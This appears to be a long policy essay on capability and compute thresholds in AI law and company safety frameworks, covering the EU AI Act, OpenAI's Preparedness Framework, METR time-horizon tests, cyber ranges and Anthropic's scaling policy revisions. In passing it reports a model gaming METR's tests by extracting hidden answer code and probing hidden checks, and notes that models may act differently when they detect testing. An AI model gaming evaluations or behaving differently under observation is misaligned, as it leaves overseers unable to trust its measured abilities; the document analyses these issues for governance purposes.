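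Kumar and Manning start with the total compute available for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year. They also assume that developers use 40 percent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They then draw models at random in each size group until the group's compute runs out, and count how many exceed the threshold.

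The forecast counts models worldwide, including some that will never come under EU law, such as those released only in China. It leaves out companies that may acquire duties by modifying existing models, and its database covers only notable models. It also assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among models much as they did before 2024. Even so, the forecast's low end is more than three times the count in April 2025.

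An increase like this is a problem because the EU law's event is relative, but its indicator is a fixed amount of training compute. The presumption is supposed to single out the most advanced models, and 165 models can't all be among them. Providers of the others can rebut the presumption, but the Commission then has to examine their arguments, which takes staff away from the most advanced models.

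Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, the median forecast would be a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a regulator could plan for. But a developer would need to know the size of its rivals' largest run, and the law would stop covering a dangerous model as soon as somebody trained a much larger one, even though the first model would be no safer.

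Before changing the threshold, legislators have to decide whether it is meant to catch a fixed level of ability or the most advanced models. Suppose developers need half as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability, while the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After three years, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 if it is meant to catch a fixed level of ability. If it is meant to catch the most advanced models, it should rise to 6.4 × 10^26, about 500 times the lower figure. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. People who agree that the EU threshold is out of date may therefore want opposite changes.

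### The power to change the number

The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission can also add other benchmarks and indicators. Article 51 says that it "shall" make these changes "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art.

This is also a trigger clause, but a vague one, because it doesn't specify when a change becomes necessary. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably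 pass the threshold within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

The EU amended the Act in 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The amended text kept the 10^25 threshold, and no delegated act appears to have changed it by late November.

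A drafter could make the duty firmer by adding a numerical trigger. For example, the Commission might have to publish a decision on whether to change the threshold, with reasons, within three months of the fiftieth model crossing it.

### Too little in the count

The compute threshold catches more and more ordinary models, but it may also miss capable ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, described this problem in a 2025 article co-written with people from Google DeepMind, which develops models that the EU law covers. When legislators drafted the Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Since then, developers have achieved large gains with reasoning training, which teaches a pre-trained model to work through problems at length.

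Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with reasoning training added. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 and 95 percent. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch believes that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

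A developer could therefore pre-train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, add 10% for reasoning training, and finish at 9.9 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. Another Epoch analysis found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. If so, a threshold between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent more compute. That was sensible then, but a year later Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. The EU also counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. This helps if reasoning training comes to use a lot of compute, but not while a little extra compute produces a large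 gain in capability.

A system's capability depends partly on things outside its own training. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the large one's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers also give models tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and users can pay for more computation on each answer. A count of training operations doesn't include the computation done when the model is used.

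The EU's treatment of modified models leaves another gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning training in o1 would have been well below that threshold. The training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero would also have been below it, since it took about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, yet it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent. A company could apply similar training to a model it had downloaded without taking on a provider's duties. The original developer might still have duties, but it would have tested a much weaker model.

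Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count for several such methods.

| Method | Why the count is too low | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuning** | US rules left unclear whether it counted | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute |
| **Reusing an existing model** | The new model inherits ability that its own training didn't pay for | Allow for savings of up to about tenfold |
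| **Enlarging an existing model** | Both versions may be below the line | Allow for savings of 20 to 76 percent |
| **More computation per answer** | The law counts only training | Include it when calculating the threshold |

With the tenfold allowance, a distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would count as 2 × 10^25 and come under the EU rules. But if another developer's distillation saved only half the compute, the same allowance would overstate that model's ability. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings. Each repair makes the indicator more accurate on average but replaces part of a count with an estimate, which companies can dispute. The last repair is particularly awkward because users decide how much computation to spend on an answer after the developer has released the model.

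### What a first filter can justify

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for danger. They defend it as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine. Tests of each model should then determine which safeguards it needs. Epoch's article reaches a similar position, on the grounds that the most capable models will probably still come from the developers who spend the most on compute.

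Whether exceeding a compute threshold is enough to justify an action depends on the action. Acting is justified if the chance that a model is dangerous is above C/(B + C), where B is the loss prevented by acting on a dangerous model and C is the loss caused by acting on a harmless one. Suppose 165 models are above the threshold and five are dangerous. If halting a dangerous model prevents a loss of 100 and halting a harmless one causes a loss of 25, a halt is justified if the chance of danger is above 20 percent. Only 3 percent of the models above the threshold are dangerous, so halting all of them would cause 3,500 more in losses than it prevented.

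Now suppose a test costs 1 per model, catches four of the five dangerous models and wrongly flags eight harmless ones. A third of the flagged models are dangerous, above the 20 percent bar. Testing all 165 models and halting the twelve that fail gives a net gain of 35. The filter limits the number of tests, since testing 2,000 smaller models as well would cost another 2,000.

Someone who expects a much larger catastrophe may reject these numbers. If halting a dangerous model prevented a loss of 1,000, the bar would fall to about 2.4 percent, and halting every model above the line would be better than doing nothing. Testing first would still be better, with a net gain of 3,635 compared with 1,000 for halting them all. Halting them all is better than testing first only if the loss is greater than about 3,600, if the tests are much worse than assumed, or if the danger arises during training,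 before anyone can test the finished model. That last possibility is the strongest argument for a halt based on compute, but it requires evidence about training that the compute count doesn't provide.

A compute trigger can therefore support a duty to notify the regulator, run tests and share the results. It can also support strong security from the start of training, because nobody can recall a stolen model if tests later show it is dangerous. Heim and Koessler would allow other precautions if the developer can drop them when they prove unnecessary. A 30-day wait before release while testers finish their work would meet that condition, but a halt with no end date would meet it only if the law also specified what evidence would lift the halt.

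The EU has begun to use its rules in this way. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained enforcement powers, the Commission's AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing, and that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

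The filter still depends on companies to report their own compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from November, which warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Outsiders can check compute more easily than most indicators, but only if developers disclose enough to estimate it or the companies that run the chips share their records.

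## Defining an AI capability precisely enough for a statute

A regulator can use a compute count to decide which models to test, but a law that attaches duties to the results must also define the ability in question. "Capable of helping someone make a biological weapon" is too broad, because a biology textbook can also help with that.

The definition must specify a task, how often or how well the model must perform it, and what help the model gets, such as tools and extra computation. If the danger is that the model helps people, the law also needs a comparison group working without the model, so that testers can measure how much it helps. Finally, the law must specify a test and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

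Company policies leave many of these details open. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangerous abilities. A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means helping them do more than they could without it.

| Element | What OpenAI's definition provides |
|---|---|
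| **Task** | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| **Level of success** | "Meaningful" assistance |
| **Help and computation allowed** | Left to OpenAI's testing process |
| **Comparison group** | Novices with a basic technical background and the tools available in 2021 |
| **Test** | Left to OpenAI's testing process |
| **Margin of error** | Left to OpenAI's testing process |

The comparison with 2021 is a good choice. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools available on the day of its release, those tools would include rival models that were nearly as good. Five models in a row could each raise a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points over the one before, adding 15 points in total without any of them exceeding a 10-point limit. However, nobody can fully recreate the tools of 2021 for a comparison group today.

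OpenAI can leave the other details open because it applies the definition itself. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Under a statute, a developer could dispute each of those open details in court.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes this from a risk threshold, which limits how likely a given level of harm may be. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack costing a given sum by more than a given number of percentage points.

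Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year.

Risk thresholds are closer to what legislators care about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Developers also have a reason to produce low estimates if high ones would stop them from proceeding. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

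It is hard to derive a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose a legislature will accept an added risk of 1 in 1,000 a year that an amateur releases a dangerous virus, and it expects two amateurs a year to make a serious attempt with a model's help. The model may then raise each amateur's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. If twenty amateurs try, the limit falls to 0.005 points. The threshold depends on the number of attempts, which no test of the model can reveal. No affordable experiment with human volunteers could detect an effect as small as 0.05 points either, so the legislature would have to choose a testable threshold and accept that its connection to the risk is a guess.

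### OpenAI's red line for AI research

Some developers worry about models that could take over AI research and speed it up too much for people to check the results in time. OpenAI sets its Critical threshold for "AI self-improvement" at fully automated AI research. A model meets it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or by producing a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

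This wording comes from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But OpenAI still assessed models against the High and Critical thresholds in November, and no replacement appears to have come out by the end of that month, so version 2 still seems to be in force.

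*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that the threshold takes effect too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached it.

The objection about timing rests partly on how much progress a company could make before the condition is met. If "several months" means six, a company doing research at five times the 2024 pace will make 30 months' worth of progress in that time, which the post puts at about three years. If "several" means three, the company will make 15 months' worth. A court would have to choose between these readings.

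The baseline is also unclear. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the step from o1 to o3 took about 20 weeks. That roughly matches the time between their full releases in December 2024 and April 2025. But only 14 weeks passed between the first preview of o1 and the announcement of o3, and a fifth of that is less than three weeks. OpenAI also decides when to release a model and what to name it, so it influences what counts as a generation.

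The critics note that Anthropic used a twofold acceleration instead of a fivefold one. A lower threshold would be met earlier but would be harder to measure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A fivefold acceleration would cut eight months to less than two, well outside that interval. But if the true figure were 14 months, a twofold acceleration would cut it to seven, which is still inside the interval. Even a fivefold change might be hard to confirm, because the estimate drew on about a decade of models and the threshold allows only "several months".

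The other condition has no agreed measurement. A research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments, writes code and notices when a result is wrong, and a model may be far better than people at one of these and worse at another. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on two models it released in November, lists tests for the Critical threshold in biology and cybersecurity, but only for the High threshold in self-improvement. One of the two models, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached that threshold. Four months earlier, none of the company's new models had reached it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

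The complaint about self-certification was based on the safety report for GPT-5.5, which included no outside evaluators for self-improvement. An outside evaluator, METR (2026), did assess a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded in June that it did not meet the Critical threshold. But OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's main measurement also failed, so it relied on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

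An expert can therefore still apply OpenAI's threshold as an open standard, by judging from all the evidence that a model clearly falls short of it. This judgment gets harder as models approach the threshold and enter what Anthropic has called a "zone of ambiguity".

### A halt at two months

The critics propose replacing OpenAI's definition with a numerical threshold. Development would halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon, as METR measures it, exceeds two months. They chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference accepts.

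METR gives a model software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long skilled people need to do it. It then fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and uses the curve to find the length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. This measure has most of the elements a statute needs: fixed tasks, a specified success rate, and a comparison with skilled people.

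"Two months" still needs a definition. It could mean about 347 working hours, at 40 hours a week, or about 1,460 calendar hours. Working hours are the natural reading because METR times people at work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* also uses working hours, equating 270 hours with nearly seven working weeks.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows a more serious problem, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, and the table compares the results with three possible legal limits, in working hours.

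| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Over one week (40)? | Over one month (173)? | Over two months (347)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As a failure** | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No | No | No |
| **Left out** | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes | No | No |
| **As a success** | Over 270 | None given | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

If a law set the limit at one month, whether the same model reached it would depend on how the testers scored cheating. The critics' limit of two months has a similar problem, because METR reported the highest figure only as "beyond 270" hours, which doesn't establish whether the model reached two months. When METR excluded the cheating, the interval ran from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

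The scoring also affects how much time a legislature would have. If time horizons doubled every four months, models would reach the two-month limit about 20 months after June 2026 on the lowest reading, nine months after on the middle reading, and within six weeks on the highest.

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for comparing honest work, but under a statute it would reward a developer whose model cheats. A model that breaks into the test to find the answers may well be able to do the task too, and the ability to break in is itself worrying. Counting cheating as success would overstate the model's research ability, because stealing an answer can take much less skill than working it out. The law could instead require testers to close the loophole and run the task again, but new loopholes may appear, and METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how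 often a model cheats.

The law must also specify which part of the interval counts. If a halt begins only when the whole interval is above the limit, a developer benefits from short tests with uncertain results. If the upper end alone is enough, uncertainty counts against the developer, which then has a reason to pay for more and better tasks. Using the upper end is the better default for a duty such as extra testing, but it would be drastic for a halt, because an upper end of 11,400 hours would exceed any limit a legislature is likely to choose.

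### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI has since proposed, in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It considers a different number, perplexity, the most promising basis for those thresholds when used alongside other evaluations.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Computing it requires no human volunteers or long tasks, and a model can't improve its score by hacking a test environment.

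A model's perplexity depends on how its developer divides text into pieces. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 200 shorter pieces and has a perplexity of 4. The two are equally good at predicting the passage, since 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. A statute could avoid this problem by measuring prediction per character on a text that developers haven't seen.

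Perplexity could serve only as a first filter because, like training compute, it indicates general ability and not a particular dangerous one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

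### The trial with 153 novices

Short of someone actually making a biological weapon, the most direct evidence of whether AI helps people do so comes from observing people who use a model while working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomized trial of this kind. (An LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The trial assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone as they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code.

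The main outcome was how many people completed the core steps of that process. In the AI group 5.2 percent did (about four people), compared with 6.6 percent in the other group (about five), so the trial found no sign that AI helped with the whole process. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A legal threshold based on the whole process and one based on growing cells might therefore give different answers from the same trial.

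The groups were also too small to rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and an improvement of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. The 0.05-point limit in the earlier example is less than a hundredth of a 6-point improvement.

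Such evidence is out of date by the time it is published, because researchers have to recruit volunteers, teach them to work safely, give them weeks in a laboratory and then analyze the results. This trial used models from mid-2025, which developers had replaced before the results were public. A legislature that relied on it in November 2026 would be judging GPT-6.2 by the performance of models more than a year older.

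A trial of an old model still has some value, but a finding of harm stays informative for longer than a finding of safety. If the old model clearly helped novices, a newer and more capable one probably would too, unless its developer had added safeguards. A finding that the old model didn't help is little evidence about its successors. A statute could therefore let a finding of harm impose duties on later models as well, while a finding of safety would clear only the model tested. Developers would rightly object that they can't run a new trial for every release, and this is the main reason a numerical rule based on human trials would be impractical.

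Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so even a recent result may not show how a model will behave in ordinary use.

### Counting steps on a cyber range

Precise definitions work best for attacks on computers. A cyber range is a simulated network where an attacker must find weaknesses, break into machines and reach a goal, such as taking control of a particular server. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges to measure how far a model gets on its own. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

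Software can record whether the model completed each step, so no panel has to decide whether its work was "meaningful". The model works alone, so the test needs no comparison group. The testers can also specify which tools and how much computation each attempt may use. Models have got further on the institute's ranges when given more computation, so a law that left out the computation allowance would let a developer pass by stopping the test early.

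Repeating the test also takes few resources. Suppose a law applies to any model that completes a range in at least 30 percent of attempts. The table shows how often testers would misclassify two hypothetical models.

| True success rate | Should the law apply? | Wrong answer with 10 attempts | Wrong answer with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | No | 32% | About 1% |
| **40%** | Yes | 17% | About 2% |

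Testers can run 100 attempts on several copies of a range at once, whereas a biology trial that needed ten times as many people might never recruit them. Testers can also evaluate a new model before its release, using the same range and scoring as for the last one.

A range can still be a poor guide to real danger. A simulated network may have no staff watching for intruders, and a model that takes over one made-up company may fail against a well-defended bank. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to finding flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which no single range can represent. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level in its Astra model, it relied on expert assessment as well as test results. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then gathered more evidence and concluded in September that the model met the threshold.

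Developers may also train a model on a published range, deliberately or by accident, so a regulator would have to keep some ranges secret and replace them periodically. Each new range should be about as hard as the one it replaces, which the regulator can check by running older models on both. If every new model eventually completes the range, the test can no longer rank them, but that matters less for a statute because the test still shows that they have passed the threshold.

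### Where a number would work now

A legislature could write a numerical rule today based on whether a model completes a specified attack on a specified cyber range. It should probably treat the result as a presumption. A developer could rebut the presumption with evidence about defended networks, and a regulator could extend it to a model that failed the test but caused serious harm elsewhere. For the other capabilities, a standard applied by an independent body would be safer than a number that depends on the scoring method or on old models.

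| Capability | Suitable test in a law today | Evidence that would justify a number |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking a computer network** | Completed runs on a secret range | Already sufficient for a presumption; scores that predict success against defended networks would support a firmer rule |
| **Completing long software projects** | A standard, with the time horizon as part of the evidence | Enough long tasks for a narrow interval, and results that barely change with the treatment of cheating |
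| **Helping novices make biological weapons** | A standard | A quick test whose results match those of human trials for several successive models |
| **Automating AI research** | A standard | Records of research speed that outsiders can check, with an agreed starting point |

For biology, the quick test might be a set of laboratory problems that a model can answer in an afternoon. Researchers would have to show that models with higher scores help novices more. A single trial can't establish that, and neither can a series in which nobody benefits, because there would be no differences for the quick test to predict.

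For AI research, outsiders would need access to a developer's internal records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes a method for analyzing how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a company. If several developers used the same method for a few years, a legislature would at least know how much acceleration is normal in a year. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether a twofold acceleration is a warning sign or a measurement error.

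A statute could let an agency replace the standard with a number once a test has proved reliable. The law might require two independent teams to test the same model and get results within a factor of two under every reasonable scoring method. METR's highest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than twenty times its lowest, so that measure would have failed the requirement in June 2026. The agency should also have to return to the standard if a test stops meeting the requirement, as a cyber range might once models have learned its layout.

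## What AI companies did as their own thresholds came near

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to apply their own capability thresholds to models that were close to crossing them. Anthropic has done so for longer. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The early versions were if-then commitments, with the required safeguards grouped into AI Safety Levels.

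Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it expected to know more about suitable safeguards once more capable models existed. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company had therefore promised to stop if it lacked safeguards that it hadn't yet specified.

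Anthropic loosened some triggers before any of them fired, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). At first, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had set, didn't justify stricter safeguards, and made it a reason for more testing instead. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve them. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold.

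In May 2025 Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards. It could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons, although it couldn't show that the risk was high. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared public goal.

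He is less sure about security. Some staff thought level 3 required Anthropic to stop its own engineers from stealing a model's weights, and others thought it didn't. Version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the safeguards, excluded sophisticated insiders from the requirement. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeated the classifiers was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is plausible, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it came due.

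### Version 3.0

The next threshold concerned AI research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had addressed the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It still published a report on the model's capacity for sabotage. In its public log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked.

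Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3.0 and dropped the implied commitment to pause. It gave three reasons. First, it had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and now put more weight on competitiveness. Third, a company could not meet the later requirements alone. For example, a RAND report described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

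Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals did from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept the level 3 protections as its own commitment and made security against most state attackers a recommendation.

The new version also requires Anthropic to publish, every three to six months, a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding public goals.

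### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. His main argument is that a developer becomes unable to show that risk is low long before it can show that risk is high. In 2023 he had instead imagined that once a model crossed a single threshold, the developer would see the danger and the evidence would also persuade governments and other companies to act.

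| What the evidence can show | What the old policy required | What rivals and governments would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk is low** | Carry on | Carry on |
| **Neither** | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready | Carry on |
| **Risk is high** | Stronger safeguards, or a pause until they are ready | Perhaps act too |

The old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause alone in the situation described in the middle row. Karnofsky expects the industry to stay in that situation for a long time. Nine months after activating its level 3 safeguards, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high, which supports his view. He thinks a company that paused under these conditions would look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks some rivals, which he doesn't name, would treat the pause as an opportunity.

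His other main argument is that the onerous consequences of crossing a threshold distort the risk assessment. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would cross the later thresholds within two years. Staff understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed thieves, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

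This could happen without anyone lying. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has probably crossed a threshold. She will probably say so if the only result is another month of testing. But if the result is a year without new models, her colleagues will ask for one more test or suggest a narrower reading of the threshold, and each request may be reasonable on its own.

Karnofsky concludes that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals. He considered keeping the old policy and using its escape clause when the time came, but thought rivals would then learn that companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy openly before that point.

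The argument about distortion is convincing, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the consequence. The company could have kept it and had an outsider do the assessment, just as Congress could have given the deficit forecast to somebody who didn't work for the president. Karnofsky replies that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. An outside assessor also wouldn't address his objection to pausing alone. That objection depends on how rivals and governments would react, and nobody has tested it.

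### The people who had relied on the promise

Karnofsky says he never meant the policy to cause a large voluntary pause, and that Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. The opening sentence of version 2.2 did give that impression.

In a list of complaints reproduced in the newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting California's SB 53. These were real sacrifices, but Anthropic chose each one at the time, and a commitment is supposed to tell people in advance what the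 company will do.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund reached a mixed judgment. They were at first rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a more credible warning than a report that admits to high risk while defending the release.

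They became more positive after looking at the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, it could have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more information. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered the loss smaller than other critics did.

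But Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They suggest promises Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it releases models above a certain level. These would have been relatively small burdens, so the argument about falling behind doesn't explain why Anthropic left them out.

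### The research threshold before and after

Anthropic has changed the AI research threshold more often than any other. The table compares the main versions, including the one in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Version | What has to happen | What Anthropic must then do |
|---|---|---|
| **2.1, lower level (March 2025)** | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Explain how it has reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals |
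| **2.1, higher level (March 2025)** | A model can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | Adopt safeguards that were still largely undefined |
| **3.0 (February 2026)** | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Pursue its security, monitoring and testing goals, and report on them with outside review |
| **3.4 (July 2026)** | Models could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | The same |

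Readers could take the wording in version 3.0 to mean doubling the output of researchers. Version 3.4 clarifies that it means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. If a normal year multiplies the computing power effectively available for AI by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

The July revision also established that the threshold is not met if AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress once reached 10 units a year without help from AI, and would now have fallen to 4. If AI keeps it at 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the pace hasn't doubled from its earlier best. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace may simply continue.

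Anthropic's definition is now more precise, but the lower level is gone. A model that automated entry-level research without doubling the pace of progress would once have required a specific argument for safety, but it would now cross no research threshold. Anthropic concedes that adding an earlier threshold may be sensible.

### Escape clause or end of the commitment

Anthropic's policy has always let the company loosen its own restrictions in response to reckless competitors, but it now does so in a much wider range of situations. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but required it to press the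 US government for regulation if it did so.

The second condition is far easier to meet. If five rivals each have an independent 30 percent chance of passing a threshold without equivalent protections, the chance that at least one will do so is 83 percent. The company could probably use the escape clause whenever it needed to, so the commitment would constrain it very little.

Version 3.0 reversed the default, so Anthropic must now delay only in certain situations, listed in an appendix. One is when it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, in which case it must delay until it matches their safeguards. Neither duty applies if rivals are close behind and nobody knows how careful they are, which is the most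 likely situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Under the escape clause in its old policy, Anthropic needed evidence about its rivals to be released from its commitment. The commitment now applies only if there is evidence about them to trigger it, so the company is free to proceed by default. It can still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

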